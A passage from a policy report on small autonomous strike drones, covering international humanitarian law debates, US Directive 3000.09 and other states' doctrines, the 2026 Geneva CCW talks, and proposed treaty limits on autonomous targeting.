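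But each precedent supports less than it appears to. A Javelin gunner picks out one tank, so the missile is a good precedent for a drone locked onto a target but not for one that searches. The Harpy does search, but for the signature of a known air-defence radar, which is a much narrower profile than the shape of a truck. Mines are the worst precedent, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because they can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

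Sari's objection concerns the duty to check the target. If the software will choose the target after launch, the user has nothing specific to check beforehand. The user also can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the drone will hit and what will be next to it. Sari doesn't conclude that such weapons are unlawful. The remaining checks have to happen after launch. The drone can hand the decision back to a human, do the checks itself, or break off the attack whenever the situation exceeds what it can assess. Handing the decision back takes time and is impossible for a jammed drone. Sari notes that judging proportionality is widely thought to be beyond current systems. That leaves breaking off, which requires the least capable software but wastes many attacks.

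According to Sari, the Red Cross starts from a different premise, that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. They must therefore be sure, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful, and the limits on area and time exist to make that possible. Sari replies that the Red Cross also wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, and that after activation only the machine can do so.

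The Red Cross has the stronger argument where the limits are very tight. If the only vehicles in a valley are tanks, a commander can be confident about every strike without having seen any of the targets. No commander could have that confidence on a public road, where Sari's point is decisive.

States in Geneva also disagreed about what a human must still be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland thought this would require constant control. Norway answered that it meant only that people must be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon at any moment when the law requires one. Pakistan worried that without this requirement, a commander could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith before launch that the attack would be lawful, no matter what the weapon was then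 capable of doing.

Norway's standard is reasonable, and a strike drone that has lost its link doesn't meet it if a civilian appears. But Finland also pointed out that the onboard software can abort an attack at any stage. A programmer could write a human judgment into the software beforehand, such as an instruction to turn away if a person comes within 20 metres of the truck. Whether that would count as meaningful human control depends on how well the software could follow the instruction.

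### Whether machines would spare more civilians

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that the law of armed conflict exists to prevent. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) voices serious concerns but also accepts that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for this. He argued that a machine doesn't panic, seek revenge or have to shoot first to save itself, so in principle it could wait for certainty before firing.

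An FPV drone with a human pilot already has much of that advantage. The pilot is several kilometres away and in no danger from the people on the screen, so the pilot doesn't have to shoot first either. Pilots can still be angry, tired or tempted to score a hit, and software might do better in those respects. But removing the soldier's anger makes no one safer if an army programs the drone to attack anything it sees.

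The claim also tends to conflate two meanings of precision, hitting the chosen target and identifying the right one. A drone with terminal guidance is less likely than an unguided one falling by inertia to miss the truck its pilot marked and hit the house beside it. This makes the people in the house safer, which is an argument for letting software finish an attack. But it doesn't show that software can tell an army truck from a civilian one, as a searching drone must. Even sophisticated weapons make this distinction indirectly. Sari describes an Israeli guided bomb, the SPICE-250, that learns the visual features of a type of target and matches them against what its seeker detects. Those features are substitutes for the legally relevant ones, such as who is using the object and for what.

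Nobody seems to have published error rates for pilots and software that faced the same targets under the same conditions, so the general claim is untested. It could well be true of radars and Shaheds, but it is much less likely to be true of people on foot, because a raised hand is smaller than a pixel until the drone is very close.

The humanitarian case is strongest for software that can only call an attack off. Once jamming has cut the link, no human can stop the attack if a civilian walks up to the target, so even a mediocre program would be an improvement. Suppose it detects, and so saves, half of the civilians who appear, but also wrongly aborts one in ten attacks that would have hit. If a guided drone costs $600 and hits half the time, those wrong aborts raise the army's cost per hit from $1,200 to $1,333. These rates are invented, but the trade-off would look similar with others.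 A program can be good enough to abort attacks long before it is fit to launch them, because a wrong abort costs the army part of a drone's value, while a wrong attack may kill a family.

An enemy could exploit such a program, for instance by placing dummies beside its trucks, which would tempt commanders to switch the program off.

### Whether a hurried click is real control

In its commentary *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, Article 36 returned to its founding complaint about the fire button in a new form, warning that automation bias could leave people making decisions in name only. It thought the draft's most important omissions were a requirement for users to understand the weapon and its likely effects, and rules on weapons that target people. In the 2026 debate, Nigeria wanted the text to rule out "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh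 didn't want the human role to become merely procedural.

The worry is well founded. An operator's approval adds little unless the operator has enough information to disagree with a proposal, enough time to use that information, and no fear of punishment for saying no. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender seem to have lacked the time, and perhaps the information too.

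But the number of seconds spent on a decision is a poor measure of human control by itself. In the intercepted Ukrainian video, the pilot took at most six seconds to confirm a target, less than a third of the time those officers are said to have spent. The pilot, however, had flown the drone there and was looking at the target. An officer approving a name may never have seen the man, and would have needed far longer to check the data behind the suggestion. The time needed also depends on the target, since six seconds can be plenty to identify a tank in an open field but far too short for a figure at the edge of a wood.

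Knowing how often operators refuse strikes would be more useful. An army could measure this by inserting deliberate errors into training exercises, such as ambulances labelled as army trucks. If an operator approves all of 30 such errors, the true refusal rate is probably below 10 percent, and the operator is doing almost nothing to protect civilians. No army appears to have published such results.

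Even a careless approval keeps one benefit of control, because investigators have a person to question. But this may be unfair to that person, since someone who has to approve ten proposals a minute takes the blame for mistakes that the pace makes unavoidable, while those who set the pace may escape it.

The September text may even encourage hurried approval of targets. An attack falls outside the description once personnel have "determined" the specific target, and in den Bosch's recorded understandings don't specify how much thought a determination requires. A manufacturer could add an approval button to a drone that finds its own targets and argue that the operator had determined each one. Before the session, Sari had discussed the danger that a nominal human contribution to one function could take a weapon out of the definition. He suggested dropping the separate verb "identify" and treating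 identification as part of selection, but the group kept all three verbs.

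## What states' own military rules require

The text agreed in Geneva is not binding, so a drone crew's orders about who chooses the target come from its own government. According to the sixth premise, neither doctrine nor law will keep a human in that decision. The United States has published unusually detailed rules on the subject, so they are a good first test of the claim about doctrine.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

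The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

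CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this wording has not changed since 2012 and has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version as a missed chance to clear up the old one's ambiguities.

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment, but it does not require anyone to approve each target, and it does not use the phrase "in the loop". An article in War on the Rocks stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article also criticizes talk of "loops" because it implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version was nine pages longer than the original but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

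Other clauses make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it would have to break off.

Losing the link after target lock probably doesn't trigger this rule by itself, because a drone that still has the marked truck in view is doing what its commander intended. The rule matters more if the drone loses sight of the truck, because a designer who followed the directive would have a good reason to make the drone turn away instead of attacking a similar truck.

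### Which side of the line a target lock falls on

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select their own targets, from semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly allows terminal guidance, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. It also allows software to find possible targets and point them out to the operator. The Bumblebee at Borysivka would therefore have been semi-autonomous under American rules, even though nobody could have stopped it after the link dropped.

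The directive probably does not cover an FPV drone that a pilot flies all the way to impact, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually. It gives wire-guided weapons as an example, and a drone on a fibre-optic cable is similar.

The directive defines a "specific group" as a particular formation and not a class of targets, much as the Geneva group's chair did in September 2026. The exception agreed in Geneva therefore closely resembles a distinction the Pentagon had already made.

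The semi-autonomous category also includes some weapons that lock on to a target after launch, with no operator watching through the camera. The crew must follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker, the sensor that finds the target, switches on. The category could cover a drone that loses its link before locking on and then searches for a truck its crew had already seen.

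The directive sets no minimum for that probability, and on a road it depends heavily on the traffic. If vehicles are spread at random and the camera takes in 300 metres of road, the chance that no other vehicle is in view is

e^(−0.3n),

where n is the average number of other vehicles per kilometre. With one vehicle every ten kilometres the chance is 97 percent, and with ten per kilometre it is 5 percent. No procedure at launch could do much about the second figure, so it would be hard to defend calling that attack semi-autonomous.

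### Weapons that meet both definitions

A weapon can meet both definitions, because one depends on what it *can* do and the other on what its users or makers *intend*. The Hornet, as Azov uses it, meets both because it can apparently find and attack targets by itself, but corps policy leaves the decision to an operator.

The directive partly resolves this by requiring senior approval for a weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if none of its modes is "intended to function" autonomously. A manufacturer could leave the code for autonomy in a drone, tell the Pentagon that nobody intends to use it, and argue that the exemption applies. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate with full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy.

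The directive gives more protection than Azov's policy in one respect. American combatant commanders, the officers in charge of each region or major mission, may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, or modify it to become one, without specific approval from Washington. The Azov corps appears to set its own policy.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

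In the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that there are plans to test the weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures. In the second, they check that the people who will use the weapon understand its limits and that developers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers must also review the weapon both times.

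A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, intended targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. This could burden developers of small drones, who often have to retrain recognition software. In principle, an update that let a drone recognize a new kind of vehicle could require approval from the same officials again. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which leaves room for small updates to go ahead without fresh approval.

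Several kinds of autonomous weapon need no senior approval. The most relevant here is a weapon that defends a base or crewed vehicle against a sudden or overwhelming attack, provided that it attacks only objects and an operator can intervene. An interceptor protecting a base from Shahed drones would normally qualify. An interceptor programmed to start an attack on its own after its link fails might not, because the operator could no longer intervene.

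The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". A war in which jamming had cut most radio links along a front might well count as urgent, so the approval requirement could lapse when the pressure to let machines choose targets was greatest. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, shows that Congress has legislated on notification of these waivers, so a waiver would not be entirely private.

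### The revision ordered in June 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The directive had never before been on a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Trump's AI mandate*, a commentary published that week, treated the update as still to come, and no revised directive seems to have been published by 5 December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available, though the Pentagon may have issued guidance that it has not released. The memorandum also called for a classified annex.

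The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to make sure that military AI is reliable and "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a strike drone after jamming has cut its link. If the revised directive applied that definition strictly to every weapon, it would restrict terminal guidance more than the 2023 version does, but the memorandum's emphasis on speed makes such strict application unlikely.

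Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the opposite outcome. A week after the order, he wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

Congress may put some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior reviews legal requirements, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, include a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each target selection.

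If Congress enacts these provisions, their effect on strike drones will depend on how officials read them, including whether a drone that an operator can stop only while the radio works has a sufficient means of intervention. Keeping the records would also be difficult, because a strike drone destroys its memory on impact and can't transmit the records beforehand if it is jammed. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work against a real enemy, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

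### The dispute with Anthropic

In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic. The company had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The June memorandum ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use of their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations says this clause is largely considered a response to the dispute. The US government evidently wants the law and its own policies, rather than suppliers' contracts, to set the limits on autonomous weapons, but the dispute is not evidence that it has put a fully autonomous weapon into service.

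### The Pentagon's purchase of small drones

The Pentagon aims to acquire more than 200,000 small drones, mainly cheap strike drones, by 2027 through its Drone Dominance Program. It ordered about 30,000 after the first competition and plans to order 60,000 after the second, which would bring the total to about 90,000, less than half the goal.

The reported results concern how well the drones fly. According to Harper, operators in the second competition flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, and all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. In the first competition, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. Harper reports no requirement for autonomy, and the programme's public results don't show whether drones are allowed, required or forbidden to choose their own targets.

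Pentagon officials will probably still have to decide whether a drone like the Hornet needs senior approval. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, led the long-range part of the competition. If the company sells the Pentagon a drone that can hunt for targets as the Hornet does, it will need that approval if officials decide it has an autonomous mode. A drone that only pursued targets an operator had marked would be exempt.

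The number of test flights matters much more for the first kind of drone than for the second. The competition averaged about 81 sorties per model. If all 81 had tested one model's ability to choose targets, and it had never chosen wrongly, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, 60,000 such drones used by the armed forces would make more than 2,000 wrong attacks. The competition was not designed to measure such errors. The directive requires realistic testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but it does not specify how many flights are enough.

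The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. In an internal memo of 30 November, officials set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They described its mission mainly as building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement does not cover who selects targets. The directive still governs that, but the command will have strong reasons to want approvals quickly.

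### Seven governments compared

No other government in the table seems to have published anything as detailed as the American directive. For some, the nearest equivalent is a statement to diplomats in Geneva, which is weaker evidence of what a military requires because drone crews may never have received it as an order.

| State | Main public position | Terminal guidance onto a marked target | Machine target selection |
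|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Allowed without senior approval | Allowed after two senior reviews, with exemptions and a waiver |
| Ukraine | Official statements; no formal definition | Allowed and in wide use | Ruled out by the statements |
| Russia | Papers for the Geneva talks, from 2019 | Allowed | Allowed; the form of human control is left to each state |
| China | Papers for the Geneva talks, 2018 and 2022 | Not in the unacceptable class | Unacceptable only in an extreme form |
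| United Kingdom | AI policy, 2022, and a directive, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed with "context-appropriate" human involvement |
| Israel | Statements in Geneva, most recently 2026 | Allowed | Allowed if people set suitable limits in advance |
| Türkiye | NATO principles, 2021, revised 2024; statements in Geneva | Allowed | Not expressly prohibited |

None of the seven prohibits terminal guidance. Only Ukraine's position rules out machine target selection altogether, and it is based on officials' statements rather than a published rule.

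### Russia and China

Russia's papers define a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned system, "other than ordnance", that carries out its missions without any involvement by an operator. A strike drone destroys itself on the target much as a missile does, so Russia could argue that its strike drones are ordnance and therefore not autonomous weapons, whatever their software does.

Russia accepts that an operator or a "higher-level control system", which needn't be human, should be able to change such a weapon's mode or deactivate it. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have fallen short of even this standard, because it had no antenna and so nothing outside it could have deactivated it. In that case, Russia's practice is consistent with its stated policy only if the drone counts as ordnance.

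China distinguishes between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons. Its 2022 paper describes the unacceptable class using five characteristics listed in its 2018 paper. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention or control throughout its task, and can't be stopped once it has started. It also kills regardless of the conditions or the target, and learns from its surroundings until it exceeds human expectations.

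On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, and hardly any real weapon would. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have had the first three. But its code apparently listed the kinds of object to attack, so it wasn't wholly indiscriminate by design, and there is no sign that it kept learning after launch. A drone that mistook half the cars on a road for army trucks would also fall outside the definition if its program stayed the same. Because a weapon must evolve by itself before it counts as unacceptable, the definition excludes nearly all the software that armies are likely to put in a cheap drone.

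The acceptable class covers only weapons that people can suspend at any time. A jammed FPV drone with terminal guidance doesn't meet that condition, but it doesn't meet the five conditions for being unacceptable either. China's papers leave a large gap between the two classes, and most of the weapons relevant to this report fall into it. China also hasn't fought a recent war in which outsiders could compare its practice with its papers.

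### The United Kingdom, Israel and Türkiye

Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible* describes the standard as "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight".

Under the 2022 policy, human involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A weapon can therefore be allowed to search for targets itself. Britain's Brimstone missile has been able to do this for about two decades. In one mode, its radar looks for armoured vehicles inside an area that the crew has set in advance. The British government also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. This is consistent with having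 Brimstone because, in British usage, a weapon isn't fully autonomous if people have set suitable limits for it.

Israel has no comparable public directive. Its view that people can exercise all the necessary control before launch is consistent with how the Harpy works. The Israeli military may not have followed its own policy when it used Lavender. After +972 Magazine's report in 2024, the military said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the legal definitions. That requirement is hard to reconcile with approvals that reportedly took 20 seconds. The military disputed the report, and there is no public record of individual approvals that would settle the dispute.

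Türkiye does not seem to have published a directive of its own either. As a NATO member, it has accepted the alliance's principles on military AI, which require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. These principles would allow a Turkish operator to mark a target for the Kargu-2 but leave open whether the drone's software may find one. The manufacturer denies that the drone can attack without an operator, so no clear breach of the principles is on record, but they are loose enough that few attacks would breach them.

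### Ukraine's stated rule and the tests over Crimea

Ukraine has the strictest stated position of the seven and one of the clearest departures from it. Its rule is that a human must make any decision to strike. If Fedorov described the Crimea test accurately, the test went beyond what this rule allows, unless officials count the order to launch as the decision to strike.

Under the American directive, an order to launch a drone at whatever trucks it finds doesn't count as selecting a target, because trucks are a class and not a specific group. Ukraine has no equivalent written definition, so a minister or a corps commander can decide what "a human decides" means.

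Ukrainian officials may have practical reasons for not writing such a rule. Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine was approving more than two new drone systems a day in 2026. Two rounds of review by three of the country's most senior officials could not keep up with that pace. But the problem seems manageable, because the American rules exempt any drone that attacks only what an operator has marked. Ukraine could do the same and reserve senior review for the few models that search for their own targets.

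Additional Protocol I already obliges Ukraine, like Russia, China and Britain, to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined that treaty, although the American directive requires legal reviews. Ukraine does not appear to have published a review of the drone it tested over Crimea, and Russia does not appear to have published one of the kind that struck Zaporizhzhia.

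## Arms control proposals for small autonomous drones

A minister or a corps commander can change a national policy overnight, so campaigners want a treaty to keep the choice of target with humans. The legal half of the sixth premise is that no treaty will stop armies from handing that choice to machines. The law of armed conflict already restricts every attack, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to draft a text, and they have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

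### How the Geneva talks ended

On 4 September 2026 the expert group in Geneva agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript. It warned that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing, and it wanted the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to order negotiations on a binding protocol.

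The conference did not order negotiations on a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one, according to the legal news service JURIST. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors could block the negotiations.

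On 21 November 2026, the parties told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it the lowest common denominator. The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but the governments that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

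Even if negotiations succeeded, a new protocol would take years to come into force. States adopted the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. On the same timetable, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would bind its first members in the second half of 2031.

### What the counts of supporters measure

Supporters of a treaty cite several numbers, and each answers a different question.

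| Count | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | November 2025 | Votes in a UN General Assembly committee on a resolution about autonomous weapons |
| 130 | August 2026 | Countries that have expressed support for a binding instrument |
| Over 70, including 66 CCW parties | August 2026 | States ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft |
| 98 | November 2026 | States that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, halfway through the review conference |

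The 156 votes for the UN General Assembly resolution are the largest count of state support but the weakest evidence of support for a treaty. The resolution asked the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation", and a government could vote for that without wanting a ban. The Stop Killer Robots coalition itself called the text modest in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and regretted that it did not launch negotiations.

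The other three counts come from Stop Killer Robots' own monitoring. The figure of 130 can exceed the CCW's membership because it includes countries that never joined the convention. The campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is stronger than JURIST's description of the 98, which includes states that were merely open to negotiating. The 66 parties made the most specific commitment because they accepted a particular draft as a starting point, though the September session later weakened that draft.

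### Which drones the proposals would cover

None of the main proposals would stop an FPV drone from finishing an attack on a truck its pilot has marked. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that "locking on" to a predefined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and the September text is similar on this point. The proposals would mainly affect drones whose software searches for targets. The table shows the likely effect on three kinds of drone.

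| Proposal | Hunts trucks without a link | Hunts soldiers without a link | Interceptor that starts its own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on targeting people | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Forbidden, unless it attacks only purely military types | Forbidden | Allowed against military drones |
| Red Cross limits on area, time, number and civilian presence | Forbidden on public roads | Forbidden near civilians | Allowed in suitably restricted airspace |
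| Means of calling off the attack, or self-destruction | Allowed if it self-destructs | Allowed if it self-destructs | Allowed with either |
| Minimum explosive load of 4 kg | Forbidden if small | Forbidden if small | Forbidden without an exemption |

### A ban on drones that hunt people

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes to ban lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

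The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked for the same ban in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports. Stop Killer Robots wants this ban too.

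Few known drones would fall under it. If Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar would, because they attacked whatever they found, including soldiers. The Zaporizhzhia drone would not, because its code apparently listed objects such as propane tanks.

Armies whose drones often lose contact with their operators could object to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Many of their targets are soldiers on foot, and under a ban a jammed drone could no longer search for them. The Red Cross replies that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a search would not seriously risk killing civilians or people who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to reach police forces and armed groups.

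Russia's general argument that existing law is enough is weak for attacks of this kind. If the law already rules out nearly every such attack, a ban would restrict a law-abiding army very little, and if it permits many of them, a ban would have a purpose.

Vehicles without a cabin are harder to classify. Developers have trained guidance software to recognise motorcycles, and a camera image taken from the front shows at least as much of the rider as of the machine. A manufacturer could say that the profile represents a vehicle, while the Red Cross could say that it represents a person. The ban would not cover truck profiles, even though trucks have drivers too, much as the 1997 treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal.

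### Only objects that are military by nature

A second Red Cross proposal would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. These are unlikely to become civilian between the weapon's launch and its impact. The Red Cross contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. The December 2025 draft contained a vaguer restriction to "military objects", which the chair's later draft dropped.

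This rule would affect more of the drones now in use than a ban on targeting people would. A Hornet could not pick out supply trucks by itself unless its software attacked only types that civilians do not drive. A drone that searched an area for oil tanks would also break the rule, because an oil tank is a civilian object until an army uses it. Saker's Scout might comply on paper, since the company says it recognises Russian military equipment. Interceptors would have little trouble complying, because a Shahed has no civilian use.

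The rule would give armies a reason to move supplies in civilian vehicles, as they already do near the front. But an operator with a working link could still attack such a vehicle after checking what it was. The rule would mainly disadvantage an army whose drones have no link deep behind enemy lines. That is currently truer of Russia than of Ukraine, which may be another reason for Russia to resist.

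### Limits on area, time and number

Besides proposing limits on the duration, area and number of strikes, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. It argues that armies already use most of these weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, where civilians are absent, and that an operator can usually intervene.

A limit on the number of strikes does little if it applies to each drone, since a strike drone attacks only once. It would have to cover the whole launch. If each drone has a probability p of attacking something civilian, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n drones does so is

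1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each drone had a 5 percent chance of error, a figure invented for illustration, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 5 percent for one drone, 26 percent for six and 92 percent for 50. Drones with identical software would not make independent errors. In the extreme case they would all be right or all be wrong, so the chance of any error would stay at 5 percent, but an error could involve all 50 drones.

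The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a model for limiting drone launches. It exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one detects and engages a single target. An army could evade a similar rule for drones by describing a launch of 90 as ten launches of nine. A treaty would therefore have to define a launch by its purpose, place and time, criteria that commanders could dispute.

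Time limits matter most for a drone that lands and waits. Crews already park fibre-optic drones beside roads for hours. If software rather than a pilot launched such a drone at the next vehicle, it would work much like an anti-vehicle mine.

States have already agreed numbers for mines. The CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996 requires that at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that disables the rest, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The two safeguards meet this standard if the first fails one time in ten and the second one time in a hundred:

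0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

At that rate, 10,000 drones that failed to find a target would leave ten live ones on the ground.

One objection to a single time limit is that it can't suit every place. Even ten seconds may be too long beside a market, though ten minutes may be safe in an empty valley. A treaty could address this by making the limit a maximum and still requiring commanders to choose a shorter time where civilians are likely to be present.

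### A way to call off the attack

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS said that people should be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that it should destroy or disable itself. Because of the "or", a jammed drone that searches for ten minutes and then destroys itself would meet the condition, even though nobody could stop it from hitting a school bus during the search.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is stricter and wants designers to let users monitor the weapon and step in. It accepts self-destruction only for weapons that do not allow this, with a backup that disables the weapon if self-destruction fails. The ICRC also says that such features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that lets a human intervene, the law may require that choice. Jamming alone would then be a weak justification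 for using a drone that searches for targets by itself if the army also had fibre-optic drones, which radio jamming does not affect.

The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. An hour would be far too long for an FPV drone, whose battery runs out well before that, so a similar rule for drones might allow only seconds.

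A rule that made drones abort when they lost their link would ban the most common use of terminal guidance if it covered targets an operator had already marked. Any truck with a jammer could then turn away approaching drones, and armies would never accept that. A rule that applied only to drones still searching for a target would be more realistic. A drone that lost its link before anyone had chosen a target would have to land, turn back or destroy itself, but one locked onto a marked truck could continue its attack. The enemy could still stop searches by jamming, so an army with poor links would probably reject this rule too.

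### Limits on size and explosive load

No government seems to have proposed a size limit for autonomous drones in Geneva, but two earlier treaties limit weapons by weight. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, which were mainly useful against people. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms. Both rules prohibit small weapons and permit larger ones because an army can scatter small explosives in great numbers.

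A similar minimum for autonomous drones, say four kilograms of explosive, would ban nearly every FPV drone that chose its own target. Jajcay's drones carried at most 1.5 kilograms. The minimum would also ban small interceptors unless the treaty exempted them.

But the minimum could make each attack more dangerous to bystanders. By the usual rule for explosions in the open, the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge. An army that switched from 1.5 to 4 kilograms would increase that distance by

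(4 ÷ 1.5)^(1/3) = 1.39,

or 39 percent, and would nearly double the area inside it. A maximum load would avoid this, but small drones would easily meet it, so it would not restrict them at all.

The argument for a minimum weight is that inspectors could check it with scales, but they couldn't check limits on software that way. A minimum would be most useful against cheap attacks on crowds, where the number of drones matters more than the size of each charge.

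### Guidance modules and exports

Governments could also control drone parts. The ICRC considers that the Arms Trade Treaty already applies to autonomous weapons, and under the December draft, states were not to transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Neither measure seems likely to stop sales of a $100 module that only follows a marked target, because the module is lawful. The United States and Russia are also not parties to the Arms Trade Treaty.

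Controls on the computers would reach further, but they would also affect farmers, film crews and university laboratories. Sun and colleagues flew their racing drone with a Raspberry Pi, a computer anyone can order. The United States has restricted sales of advanced electronics to Russia since 2022, yet investigators found small Nvidia computers in Russia's V2U drone and in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia. The software is even harder to control because it can be copied for free and carried on a memory card.

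Export controls may work better against armed groups than against states. A group without engineers needs a finished product with the recognition software already trained and connected to the flight controller. Governments can license that product as a weapon even if they can't track every chip in it. Such licensing would do little to keep humans in targeting decisions in Russia or Ukraine, since both build their own drones.

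### Ways round the consensus rule

Supporters of a treaty can start negotiations without waiting for the United States and Russia. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) cites Article 8 of the CCW, which requires the UN secretary-general to convene a negotiating conference open to every country if a state proposes a new protocol and a majority of the parties agree. A majority is 65 parties, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate.

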